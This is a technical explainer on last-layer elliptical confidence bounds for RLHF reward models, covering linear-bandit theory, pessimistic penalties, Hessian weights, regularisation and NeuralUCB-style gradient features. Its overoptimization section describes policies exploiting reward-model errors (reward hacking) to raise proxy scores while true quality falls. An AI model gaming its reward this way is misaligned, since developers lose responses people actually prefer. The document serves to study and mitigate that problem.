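# Last-layer elliptical confidence bounds for reward models

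## Reward models and the linear-bandit measure of uncertainty

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. The score is an estimate from a finite set of human judgements, so it has some error, which is larger for some responses than for others. Last-layer elliptical confidence bounds estimate the size of that error. The formula comes from the theory of linear bandits, decision problems in which a learner must choose actions using only noisy samples of their rewards. It uses one matrix product to give each response an error bar, which a developer can subtract from the score for caution or add to it when looking for informative new data.

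### From comparisons to a score

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, describe the usual construction. A developer takes a pretrained language model and puts one linear layer on top of it. For a prompt x and a response y, the network computes a vector e(x,y) of length d, the last-layer embedding, where d is typically a few thousand. The linear layer, or head, is a weight vector θ of the same length, and the reward is the inner product of the two:

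r(x,y) = θ·e(x,y)

Annotators usually pick the better of two responses to the same prompt rather than score each one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that response y₁ beats y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function. A reward difference of 0 gives y₁ a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset, and normally updates both the head and the layers that compute the embedding. The loss depends only on reward differences, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change it.

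The language model in training, called the policy, then learns to produce responses with high reward. The standard objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's, and a larger KL coefficient β penalizes that difference more heavily.

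### Overoptimization

The policy maximises the reward model's score (the proxy reward), while developers care about what people would think of the responses (the gold reward). Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the gap in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a fixed reward model in place of human annotators so that they could measure gold reward throughout. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their finding that gold reward rises like the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then declines. Overoptimization is the phase in which gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimization, though with smaller gains each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

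*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with three responses. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their values on a spurious feature are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The proxy reward is 60% quality and 40% spurious feature, or 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst response has the highest proxy reward. That response does little harm while it is rare, and the proxy still ranks the two common responses correctly. But the policy that solves the KL-regularised objective weights each response by its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the proxy reward. This multiplies the odds of the worst response against the best by exp(0.02/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.01 and about 22,000 when β is 0.002.

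An imperfect proxy does not always produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the rankings unchanged, so optimisation does no damage. The damage depends on whether the error is large and positive on the responses that optimisation favours.

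Chance alone can cause that. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, consider a learner that has a fixed dataset of noisy rewards for a list of actions and picks the action with the highest average. The average for an action that appears N times has variance 1/N, so rare actions have the most erratic averages, and the highest averages tend to belong to rare actions that got lucky. Suppose there are 100 actions and all true rewards are zero. The expected value of the highest average is about 2.5 with one observation per action and about 0.25 with 100 observations per action. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the maximum creates an error. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation between the policy and the estimation error.

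The elliptical width measures only error that more data can remove, such as the error in the lucky-action problem. It does not measure the error in the three-response example, where the spurious feature stays in the reward formula however many comparisons the annotators supply.

### The linear bandit and the confidence ellipsoid

In a linear bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, each with a known feature vector v, and observes a reward equal to θ*·v plus noise. The unknown vector θ* is the same for all options. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, used this model to choose articles for the Yahoo front page. The features described the reader and the article, and the reward was a click. In a test on a log of more than 33 million events, their algorithm, LinUCB, drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit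 that ignored the features.

To apply this setup to language models, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat the prompt as the context, the response as the option and the model without its last layer as the feature map. They hold the feature map fixed, though they note in a footnote that reward training can also change it in practice. The derivation below requires the same simplification.

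Suppose the learner has seen features v₁, …, vₙ with rewards r₁, …, rₙ. Ridge regression picks the θ that minimises the squared prediction error plus λ‖θ‖², where λ is a small positive constant. The answer has a closed form:

θ̂ = M⁻¹ Σ vᵢrᵢ, with M = λI + Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ

The feature matrix M, of size d by d, records how much data points in each direction of feature space. Writing each reward as θ*·vᵢ + εᵢ, with εᵢ for the noise, splits the error of the estimate in two:

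θ̂ − θ* = M⁻¹ Σ vᵢεᵢ − λM⁻¹θ*

The noise produces one term, and the other is the pull towards zero that λ exerts. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, bound both. If the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and θ* has bounded length, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true vector lies in the ellipsoid

(θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂) ≤ ρ²

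where the radius ρ depends on the noise, the dimension, the amount of data and δ. A bound on any single prediction then takes one line. Insert M to the power −½ and +½ between the two vectors and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product never exceeds the product of the lengths:

|v·θ̂ − v·θ*| = |(M^(−½)v)·(M^(½)(θ̂ − θ*))| ≤ √(vᵀM⁻¹v) · ρ

The square root is the elliptical width w(v), so the prediction error is at most the radius ρ times w(v). This bound is tight because the ellipsoid always contains a head for which the error equals ρ·w(v). The lower bound θ̂·v − ρ·w(v) is therefore the lowest reward that any head in the ellipsoid assigns to v.

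The ellipsoid constrains θ̂ − θ* itself, so the bound holds for every v simultaneously. This matters for reward models because policy training searches for responses whose reward θ̂ overestimates, which makes v depend on θ̂. A confidence interval that holds only for a v fixed in advance gives no guarantee for a v selected this way.

With preference data, the learner sees comparisons, not numerical rewards, so it uses maximum likelihood instead of ridge regression. M is then computed from embedding differences, but the formula for the confidence width has the same form.

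### Why the width shrinks where there is data

In a two-dimensional example with λ = 1, the training set has 99 unit-length features along the horizontal axis and 3 along the vertical. M is then diagonal with entries 100 and 4. A unit vector has width 1/√100 = 0.1 horizontally and 1/√4 = 0.5 vertically, so the ellipsoid of plausible heads is five times as long vertically as horizontally. Many vertical weights fit the three observations about equally well, so a response whose embedding points that way has an uncertain score. In a direction with no data, only λ constrains the weight, and the width is 1/√λ = 1.

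The same holds in any dimension along the eigenvectors of M. When each option has its own axis, as with Jin and colleagues' list of actions, the width is 1/√(λ + N), the standard error of an average with λ as a small correction. The elliptical width extends this count to options that share features, so a response nobody has compared can still have a small width if the training data covers the direction of its embedding.

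Adding one observation of v changes w² to w²/(1 + w²), so new data reduces the width most where the width is large. In the example, one more vertical observation lowers the vertical width from 0.5 to 0.447, while one more horizontal observation lowers the horizontal width only from 0.1 to 0.0995.

The formula does not include the labels, so for fixed features the width is the same whether annotators agreed or contradicted one another. The width is also proportional to the length of v, so if two responses have embeddings that point the same way, the one with the longer embedding gets the larger error bar.

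Li and colleagues also give a Bayesian interpretation. With a Gaussian prior on the head, the posterior has mean θ̂ and covariance M⁻¹, so w(v) is the posterior standard deviation of the predicted reward. Readers who distrust worst-case bounds can use this interpretation of the width and choose ρ as a number of standard deviations.

### Adding the bound or subtracting it

LinUCB chooses the option with the highest value of θ̂·v + ρ·w(v). This strategy, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, works because the learner observes the outcome of its choice. It either receives a high reward or gets a poor result that shrinks the width in that option's direction and lowers the inflated score.

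Early proofs for such algorithms treated observations as independent, even though an algorithm that uses past clicks to choose the next article makes them depend on one another. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point this out in the conference version of *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* and name Li and colleagues among those who missed it. They correct the error with a self-normalised bound, which measures the accumulated noise Σ vᵢεᵢ in a norm defined by the same data, through M⁻¹. The bound holds at all rounds simultaneously, and in their experiments the smaller confidence sets cut the regret (the reward lost relative to always choosing the best option) by an order of magnitude compared with an earlier algorithm. The same dependence arises in RLHF whenever developers collect new comparisons on responses from a policy shaped by earlier comparisons.

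With a fixed dataset there is no next observation, and optimism becomes harmful. Jin and colleagues studied this setting, called offline reinforcement learning, and proposed subtracting the uncertainty instead of adding it, so that the chosen option is the one with the highest θ̂·v − ρ·w(v). In the two-axis example, suppose ρ = 1 and the estimated rewards are 0.5 for the horizontal option and 0.8 for the vertical one, with widths w(v) of 0.1 and 0.5. The vertical option wins on the plain estimate and also with the bonus, by 1.3 to 0.6. With the penalty, the horizontal option wins by 0.4 to 0.3, because three observations of the vertical option are too few to support its lead of 0.3.

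Caution costs something too, since the vertical option may really be better. The gain is in what the learner's loss depends on. Let v* be the best option, v̂ the one with the highest lower bound, and L(v) that lower bound. If the ellipsoid contains θ*, then

θ*·v* − θ*·v̂ ≤ θ*·v* − L(v̂) ≤ θ*·v* − L(v*) ≤ 2ρ·w(v*)

The true reward of v̂ is at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound at v* because v̂ has the highest one. The lower bound at v* is below the true reward there by at most twice the error bar, so the loss from choosing v̂ is also at most twice the error bar at v*. This bound depends only on how well the data covers the best option. For a learner that follows θ̂ alone, the bound is ρ·w(v*) + ρ·w(v̂), and v̂ may well have won because its width was large. Jin and colleagues prove the multi-step version of the result and show that, under linear assumptions, no method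 can improve on it by more than factors of the dimension and the number of steps. The argument needs the error bar to be valid at every option the learner might pick, so *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) classifies the method as pointwise pessimism.

### The cost compared with an ensemble

The usual alternative is to train several reward models from different random seeds and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. Policy training then requires keeping all of them in memory and querying each one for every response. Zhang and colleagues note that ensembles whose members share a base network and differ only in small adapter weights use less memory but still need one query per member.

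Computing the elliptical width requires one trained model. A developer passes the training data through it once to accumulate M, then stores the inverse of M. The model already computes an embedding to score each new response, so the width adds one product of order d² operations. For d = 4,096, the stored inverse holds 16.8 million numbers, about 67 megabytes in single precision. A reward model with seven billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits, and an ensemble of five such models takes 70. Zhang and colleagues stress that the method also works with any existing reward model without retraining. Their derivation assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves an additive constant in the bound, which they drop because it is the same for all responses.

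A last-layer width takes less compute than an ensemble, but it may or may not be as informative, and ensembles are themselves a flawed measure of uncertainty. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that ensemble members with the same pretraining make correlated errors, so they can agree on a wrong score. A last-layer width doesn't solve this problem either, since it takes a single set of pretrained features as given.

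## Computing the width from preference comparisons

With preference data, the features that enter M are differences between the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses. A developer computes the width in six steps:

1. Freeze the trained reward model, run it over every comparison and record e(x,y) for the chosen and the rejected response.
2. Subtract the two embeddings: z = e(x, chosen) − e(x, rejected).
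3. Add up the outer products zzᵀ over the whole dataset.
4. Add λI to obtain M.
5. Invert M once and store the result.
6. For a new response y, take a reference response y₀ to the same prompt, form v = e(x,y) − e(x,y₀), and compute w(v) = √(vᵀM⁻¹v).

The embeddings in step 1 have to come from the finished model. Training changes them, so vectors saved during training do not match the ones the finished model computes for new responses.

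In two dimensions with λ = 1, a training set of 100 differences equal to (1,0) and 4 equal to (0,1) gives M = diag(101, 5). The width is 1/√101 = 0.100 for (1,0) and 1/√5 = 0.447 for (0,1). For a response that differs from its reference by (1,1), the width is √(1/101 + 1/5) = 0.458, nearly all of it from the second coordinate.

### The Bradley–Terry Hessian and its missing weights

For one comparison with difference z, the Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(θ·z). Its gradient is −(1 − σ(θ·z))z. Differentiating once more gives σ′(θ·z)zzᵀ, where σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). The sum over the data, plus the ridge term (λ/2)‖θ‖², therefore has the Hessian (matrix of second derivatives)

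H = λI + Σ σ′(θ̂·zᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

H measures how steeply the loss rises as the head moves away from θ̂. *RewardUQ* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the Laplace approximation, which models the posterior over heads as a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹.

The weight σ′ depends on the gap in reward between the two responses. It is 0.25 when the gap is 0, 0.197 when it is 1 and 0.045 when it is 3. Comparisons between evenly matched responses are the most informative because the model can't predict which response will win. At a gap of 3, the model gives the higher-reward response a 95% chance of winning, so the annotator's choice usually just confirms the prediction.

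The matrix M in the procedure is H with every weight set to 1. *RewardUQ* attributes this simplification to Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, and explains that it saves computation. The weights depend on θ̂, which changes after each round of active learning, where developers choose which comparisons to label next. Keeping the weights would mean recomputing the whole sum after each round, while without them a new comparison only adds one more outer product. *RewardUQ* drops the weights too, to keep its own evaluation practical.

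That reason doesn't apply to a finished reward model with a fixed dataset, where the weighted and unweighted sums each take one pass over the data. The weights can also change the widths considerably. Suppose the head in the example is θ̂ = (3,0). The 100 comparisons along (1,0) then have a gap of 3 and a weight of 0.045, and the 4 along (0,1) have a gap of 0 and a weight of 0.25. So H = diag(5.52, 2), which gives widths of 0.426 and 0.707, compared with 0.100 and 0.447 without the weights. The first width is still smaller, but the ratio of the second to the first falls from 4.5 to 1.7.

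If no gap in the training data exceeds G and γ = σ′(G), then γM ≼ H ≼ M (A ≼ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalues), so the weighted width lies between w and w/√γ. Zhu and colleagues also use an unweighted matrix, and their radius includes a factor of 1/γ, so the most lopsided comparison that their assumptions allow widens the error bar for every response. In practice much of this extra width is harmless, because when most gaps are small, most weights are close to 0.25 and tuning the radius absorbs the common factor. The unweighted form also has an advantage when a reward model overfits its data. Overfitting inflates the gaps and makes the weights too small, whereas M depends only on the embeddings.

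### Why the width needs a reference

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of that prompt's rewards does not change the Bradley–Terry loss. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to one unknown constant per prompt.

Any component of e(x,y) that depends only on the prompt cancels in z, so the comparisons provide no data about it. A width computed from a single embedding still includes it. Suppose that two responses to the same prompt share a component of length 10 in a direction without data, that λ = 1, and that the rest of their embeddings would have widths of 0.1 and 1. If M has no cross terms between the two parts, the full widths are √(100 + 0.01) = 10.00 and √(100 + 1) = 10.05. Both penalties are then about 10 times the radius, and they differ by 0.05 times the radius when they should differ by 0.9 times.

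Zhu and colleagues give a smaller example of the same problem. One prompt has two responses with features (1,1) and (1,0), so the only difference in the data is (0,1). Their feature matrix (an average over the data, plus λI) is diag(λ, 1 + λ). The width of (1,1) is 10.05 at λ = 0.01 and grows without limit as λ approaches 0. Subtracting the other response's features from (1,1) leaves (0,1), whose width is below 1 for any positive λ. Their algorithm therefore subtracts a reference vector from all features. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

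A single reference vector suits Zhang and colleagues' algorithm because the algorithm bounds a policy's average reward over all prompts. When each response gets its own penalty, the reference has to change with the prompt because the shared component does. Step 6 therefore uses a response to the same prompt. Their final training objective also contains reference responses, which can be annotated good answers or outputs of the model before reinforcement learning, but it subtracts the average of these responses' embeddings over prompts.

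The choice of reference affects which response wins. With M = diag(101, 5) and a radius of 1, let response A have the embedding (0,0) and a reward of 1.0, and response B the embedding (0,2) and a reward of 1.5. The width of their difference is 0.894. If A is the reference, A keeps its score of 1.0 and B's score drops to 1.5 − 0.894 = 0.61, so A wins. If B is the reference, B wins by 1.5 to 0.11. The penalised score is a lower bound on how much better a response is than the reference, so the reference wins when there is too little data to tell which response is better. A developer should therefore choose a reference that would be acceptable as an output.

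*RewardUQ* computes each response's width from its embedding alone, then bounds a preference probability by combining the upper end of one response's interval with the lower end of the other's. In Zhu and colleagues' example with λ = 0.01, the two separate widths add up to 20.05, while the width of the difference is 0.995, so separate intervals overstate the uncertainty about the comparison by a factor of about 20. Ensembles have a related problem because their members can disagree about the arbitrary constant. *RewardUQ* adds a loss term to their training that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

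### Summing individual embeddings instead of differences

Zhang and colleagues build their matrix in another way. They sum the outer products of all individual embeddings, chosen and rejected, and add λI. For a pair with embeddings a and b, the contribution to this pooled matrix splits into two parts:

aaᵀ + bbᵀ = ½(a − b)(a − b)ᵀ + ½(a + b)(a + b)ᵀ

The first part is half the contribution to the difference matrix. The second part grows with what the two responses have in common, which does not affect the annotator's choice. The pooled width is therefore at most √2 times the difference width, and it can be far smaller.

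For example, a dataset might have 100 pairs with embeddings (1,3) and (0,3), again with λ = 1. The second coordinate might encode formality, with both responses in each pair equally formal. Every difference is (1,0), so the difference matrix is diag(101, 1). The pooled matrix has 101 and 1,801 on the diagonal and 300 off it.

| Direction | Width from the difference matrix | Width from the pooled matrix |
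|---|---|---|
| (1,0), compared 100 times | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| (0,1), never compared | 1.000 | 0.033 |

Annotators never compared responses that differed in formality, so the comparisons do not constrain the second weight of the head. The pooled matrix nevertheless gives the formality direction the smaller width. The radius multiplies both widths by the same number, so tuning it cannot correct their order.

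Zhang and colleagues do offer a proof that the true head lies within a fixed radius of the estimate, measured with the pooled matrix. The following check of that proof is a new calculation from the formulas in their appendix, not a published criticism. The proof borrows a step from work on generalised linear bandits by Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), and the borrowed step leads to

‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_M ≤ ‖G(θ̂)‖²_M⁻¹ / κ²

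Here the left side is (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀM(θ̂ − θ*), the norm on the right uses M⁻¹ in the same way, and κ is a lower bound on the slope of the choice probability. G(θ̂) sums, over all responses, the difference between the choice probabilities under θ̂ and under θ*, times the embedding. The two probabilities in a pair add up to 1, so their errors are equal and opposite, and G reduces to

G(θ̂) = Σ [σ(θ̂·zᵢ) − σ(θ*·zᵢ)] zᵢ

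Only the differences zᵢ remain. If the estimated head is wrong by t in the second coordinate and correct in the first, every θ̂·zᵢ equals θ*·zᵢ, so G and the right side are both zero. With the pooled matrix, the left side is 1,801t². The inequality fails for every nonzero t, so the step is invalid.

With the difference matrix, the left side is t², which comes entirely from λI. Zhu and colleagues account for this term by assuming a bound B on the length of the head and adding a multiple of λB² to the squared radius. For n pairs like these, the pooled matrix would require a squared radius of at least (1 + 18n)t². With n = 100, the radius is at least 42.4|t|, and multiplying it by the width of 0.033 gives an error bar of 1.4|t|. A valid radius therefore exists, but it has to grow with the dataset, which cancels the apparent precision.

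The pooled width measures how far a response lies from the training responses, and Zhang and colleagues motivate it as a test of similarity to the training data. It is large when a response's embedding points in a direction that no training response had. If the embeddings in each pair were independent draws with mean zero, the two matrices would agree in expectation. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a style, and the pooled width can be small on these shared features even when the data provide no evidence about how they affect the reward.

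Subtracting the pair's mean from both embeddings before summing their outer products fixes this with little extra computation. The embeddings become z/2 and −z/2, where z is their difference, and their outer products add up to ½zzᵀ. For K responses to one prompt, the sum of the K centred outer products equals the sum of the outer products of all K(K − 1)/2 pairwise differences, divided by K. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) also centres embeddings per prompt, but uses the squared width as a bonus for novel answers to mathematics and programming problems, where a program checks correctness instead of a reward model.

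### Choosing λ

In directions without data, λ alone sets the width. Setting λ to zero usually leaves M without an inverse. Zhu and colleagues describe an exception in which all responses belong to one prompt and each response has its own axis. If chains of comparisons connect all the responses, the rewards are determined up to a shared constant, and requiring the weights to sum to zero fixes that constant. With many prompts, comparisons within a prompt don't connect it to other prompts, so at least one constant per prompt remains undetermined.

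In the Bayesian reading, λ sets the prior uncertainty about reward differences. *RewardUQ* places a Gaussian prior with covariance I/λ on the head, so before any data, the reward difference between two responses whose embeddings differ by v has standard deviation ‖v‖/√λ, in the log-odds units of the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that two responses to a prompt typically have embeddings 10 apart. With λ = 0.01, the prior standard deviation is 100, which implies that annotators would be practically unanimous about almost every pair. A standard deviation of 2 seems more sensible, and it requires λ = 25. This value assumes the weighted Hessian. The weights are at most 0.25, so a developer who drops them should multiply λ by about four to keep the same balance between prior and data.

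This also means that a value of λ chosen for one model can't be reused for another without checking the embeddings. Multiplying all embeddings by 10 and dividing the head by 10 leaves every reward unchanged, but changes the widths just as dividing λ by 100 would.

Papers also differ in whether they sum or average over the data. Zhu and colleagues average the outer products before adding λI. Once λ is adjusted to match, this makes their widths larger by a factor of √n and their radius smaller by the same factor. *RewardUQ* uses the same λ in two places, adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to an averaged training loss and λI to a summed Hessian. Its main tuning set has about 62,000 comparisons, so λ = 0.01 with an average corresponds to λ = 620 with a sum. For a unit vector in a direction the data doesn't cover, using λ = 0.01 in the summed matrix gives a width of 10, while λ = 620 gives about 0.04. Anyone who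 copies a published λ has to check whether it was meant for a sum or an average.

For the averaged matrix, Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which in theory achieves the best rate up to a constant. In the summed convention, n drops out. With d = 4,096, δ = 0.05, and both B and the maximum embedding length equal to 1, the formula gives about 106,000. If the differences also have length 1, 60,000 comparisons add an average of only about 15 per direction to the summed matrix. Such a large λ would make the width nearly the same in all directions and defeat its purpose. Practitioners use much smaller values. *RewardUQ* searched over 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and each was best for at least one base model. Tuyls and colleagues set λ to 1 for whole responses and to 0.1 when they applied the bonus token by token.

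### Computing cost, precision and updates

Most of the computation is the pass over the 120,000 training responses to obtain their embeddings, and the matrix work adds little. A reward model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token, or 7 trillion for a response of 500 tokens. With d = 4,096, accumulating M from 60,000 comparisons takes about 2 trillion operations, less than scoring one such response, and inverting it takes on the order of d³, or 70 billion. A developer who adds each zzᵀ to the sum as it arrives doesn't need to store the embeddings, which would take up about 2 gigabytes in single precision. The reference responses add one embedding per prompt, which the developer can compute in advance.

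Numerical precision needs more care than memory. If the largest eigenvalue of M is 10⁶ and λ is 0.01, their ratio is 10⁸, but single-precision numbers carry only about seven digits. Rounding errors then exceed the smallest eigenvalues, which determine the largest widths. In their token-by-token experiments, Tuyls and colleagues found double precision necessary for all computations with the matrix. In double precision, the inverse takes 134 megabytes at d = 4,096.

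They also shrank the embeddings to 512 dimensions with a sparse random projection, which makes the matrix 64 times smaller. The projection loses little that matters for a novelty bonus, but it breaks the derivation of an error bar on a reward, because the reward is a linear function of the full embedding and generally not of the projected one.

When new comparisons arrive, there is no need to invert M again. The Woodbury identity, in its form for a single new difference z (also known as the Sherman–Morrison formula), gives the new inverse directly:

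M⁻¹ − (M⁻¹z)(M⁻¹z)ᵀ / (1 + zᵀM⁻¹z)

Updating the inverse this way takes on the order of d² operations, while a fresh inversion takes on the order of d³. In the first example, adding one comparison with difference (1,1) to M = diag(101, 5) lowers the width of (1,1) from 0.458 to 0.417 and the width of (0,1) from 0.447 to 0.409. The width of (1,0) barely changes.

Since the width does not depend on the labels, a developer can pick the candidate pair with the largest width, update the inverse as if an annotator had already judged it, repeat until the batch is full, and then send the whole batch to annotators. Tuyls and colleagues use the same loop to select a varied set of answers from a large pool. This works only while the embeddings stay fixed and the matrix is unweighted. If a developer retrains the layers below the head, every stored difference is out of date, and the procedure starts again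 from step 1.

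## Choosing the features: last layer, adapter weights or all gradients

A width computed from last-layer embeddings covers uncertainty about the head only. It treats the layers that produce the embedding as exact, although the same limited set of comparisons trained them too. To include those layers, a developer can replace the embedding with a gradient. Let W be the weights below the head. A small change in all the weights changes the reward by approximately

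Δr ≈ (∂r/∂θ)·Δθ + (∂r/∂W)·ΔW

This expression is linear in the weight changes, so the elliptical formula still applies, with the gradient as the feature vector. Because r = θ·e(x,y), the gradient with respect to the head weights, ∂r/∂θ, is the embedding e(x,y), so the last-layer embedding is the head's part of the full gradient.

Using adapter weights is a compromise between using only the last layer and using all gradients. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix and trains a correction BA, where B has only a few columns and A only a few rows. Features taken from the gradient with respect to A and B account for uncertainty in what fine-tuning could have changed, but treat the pretrained weights as exact.

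The choice matters enormously for memory. For a seven-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, embeddings of length 4,096 and rank-8 adapters on two square matrices per layer, the sizes are:

| Features | Uncertain weights | Number of features | Full matrix in 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer embedding | Head | 4,096 | 67 megabytes |
| Adapter gradients | LoRA corrections | 4.2 million | 70 terabytes |
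| Full gradients | All weights | 7 billion | 196 exabytes |

### What the last layer can miss

A tiny reward model r = θ(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂) has the single number u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ as its embedding. Suppose training ends with θ = 1, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0. In each of 99 comparisons, the chosen response had inputs (1,0) and the rejected one had (0,0). A new response with inputs (1,1) has embedding 1, the same as the chosen responses, so with λ = 1 its last-layer width is only 0.1.

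The gradient with respect to (θ, u₁, u₂) is (1,1,0) for the chosen responses and (1,1,1) for the new one. With these features, the new response has a width of 1.005. No comparison involved x₂, so the data do not determine u₂, and only the gradient width includes that uncertainty.

More generally, the squared width is the smallest value that the following sum can take over all choices of coefficients aᵢ:

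w(v)² = min ‖v − Σ aᵢvᵢ‖²/λ + Σ aᵢ²

The width is small when a small-coefficient combination of training features reproduces v. Adding coordinates to the features can only increase the error with which a given combination reproduces v, so for the same data and λ, the full-gradient width is never smaller than the last-layer width.

A larger width is not necessarily better. A language reward model has far more weights than training comparisons, so part of almost every new gradient lies outside the span of the training gradients. If that part dominates, the width is close to ‖v‖/√λ, so it depends mainly on the length of the gradient. Gradient features are therefore useful only if the gradients of different responses overlap substantially.

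### NeuralUCB

Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, analysed this overlap. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, is LinUCB with full-gradient features. It predicts the reward of an option x with a network f(x) that has m units in each hidden layer, and works as follows:

1. Initialise the network with random weights and set M = λI.
2. For each option, compute the prediction f(x) and the gradient g(x) at the current weights.
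3. Choose the option with the highest f(x) + ρ√(g(x)ᵀM⁻¹g(x)/m).
4. Observe its reward and add g(x)g(x)ᵀ/m to M.
5. Retrain the network from its initial weights on all observations so far, with a penalty on the distance from those initial weights, and return to step 2.

The analysis relies on the neural tangent kernel, the fixed function of two inputs that the inner product g(x)·g(x′)/m approaches when a network has very many units per layer. In such a network, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data, so the output stays close to its linear approximation around the initial weights and the gradients barely change during training. Zhang and colleagues rely on the same kind of limit to justify last-layer confidence widths for reward models.

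With T rounds and K options per round, the learner meets TK inputs. Let H be the matrix of kernel values between all of them. Zhou and colleagues assume that H has an inverse, which makes the gradients linearly independent. Some weight vector near the initial one then reproduces the true rewards exactly on these inputs, whatever the reward function is. This vector is used only in the proof, where it serves the same role as the true head θ* in a linear bandit. Its distance from the initial weights is at most √(2hᵀH⁻¹h/m), where h lists the true rewards. The distance is large when inputs with similar gradients have very different rewards.

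A direct application of linear-bandit theory would give a regret that grows with the number of weights, which makes the bound useless. Zhou and colleagues replace that number with the effective dimension

d̃ = log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ)

If hᵀH⁻¹h stays bounded, the regret is at most of order d̃√T, up to logarithmic factors. The effective dimension d̃ is roughly the number of directions that the gradients occupy. With T = 10,000 rounds, four options per round and λ = 1, inputs spread evenly over 20 directions give d̃ ≈ 14. Then d̃√T is about 1,400, compared with a maximum regret of 10,000 for rewards between 0 and 1. If all 40,000 gradients are orthogonal, so that H is the identity, d̃ is about 2,600 and d̃√T is about 26 times the maximum regret. Gradient features therefore give a useful guarantee only when d̃ is much smaller than √T.

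The theorem also requires enormous networks, because one condition in the proof makes the network width m grow at least as fast as T⁷, which is 10²⁸ for 10,000 rounds. Zhou and colleagues considered this requirement too pessimistic and used 20 units for synthetic problems and 100 for real data.

The NeuralUCB experiments included synthetic problems with 20-dimensional inputs, four options and rewards such as 10(x·a)² and cos(3x·a), plus Gaussian noise. They also used four classification datasets (Covertype, Magic, Statlog and the handwritten digits of MNIST), turned into bandits in which choosing the correct class earns the reward. The confidence radius was a tuned constant instead of the theoretical value. Over 10 runs, NeuralUCB had substantially lower regret than LinUCB, which failed on nearly all tasks. A network that explored by occasionally choosing at random had regret between the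 two. An ensemble of 10 networks came close to NeuralUCB on some datasets.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the gradients from the initial weights and updates only the linear model on top of them. It matches the neural tangent kernel theory most closely but performed worse than NeuralUCB. NeuralUCB's good results therefore depended partly on features that changed during training, while the proof requires them to stay almost constant.

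### Neural-LinUCB

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, restrict the width to the last layer. Their algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, follows the neural-linear method that Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek tested in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (2018): a network learns the features, and a linear model on its last hidden layer supplies the uncertainty. Neural-LinUCB works as follows:

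1. Compute the embedding e(x) of each option with the current network.
2. Choose the option with the highest θ̂·e(x) + ρ·w(e(x)).
3. Observe the reward, add e(x)e(x)ᵀ to M and refit the head by ridge regression.
4. After a fixed number of rounds (100 in the experiments), retrain the layers below the head on past data.

Step 4 leaves the earlier terms of M unchanged, so M mixes embeddings from different versions of the network. Riquelme and colleagues avoided this by passing all past data through the network again after each update.

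The regret bound has two terms. The first is of order d√T, as in a linear bandit with d features. Leaving out logarithms, constants and powers of the depth and of d, the second is

T · m^(−1/6) · E, with E = √((r − r̃)ᵀH⁻¹(r − r̃))

Here r is the vector of true rewards for all TK inputs, r̃ is the vector of the network's predictions, and H is again the kernel matrix, now for the layers below the head. The second term appears because the proof splits the true reward into a part that is linear in the current embedding and a remainder that the lower layers would still have to learn. The elliptical width bounds the error in the linear part only. The remainder also biases the estimated head, so Xu and colleagues need a correction term that the standard confidence ellipsoid does not have.

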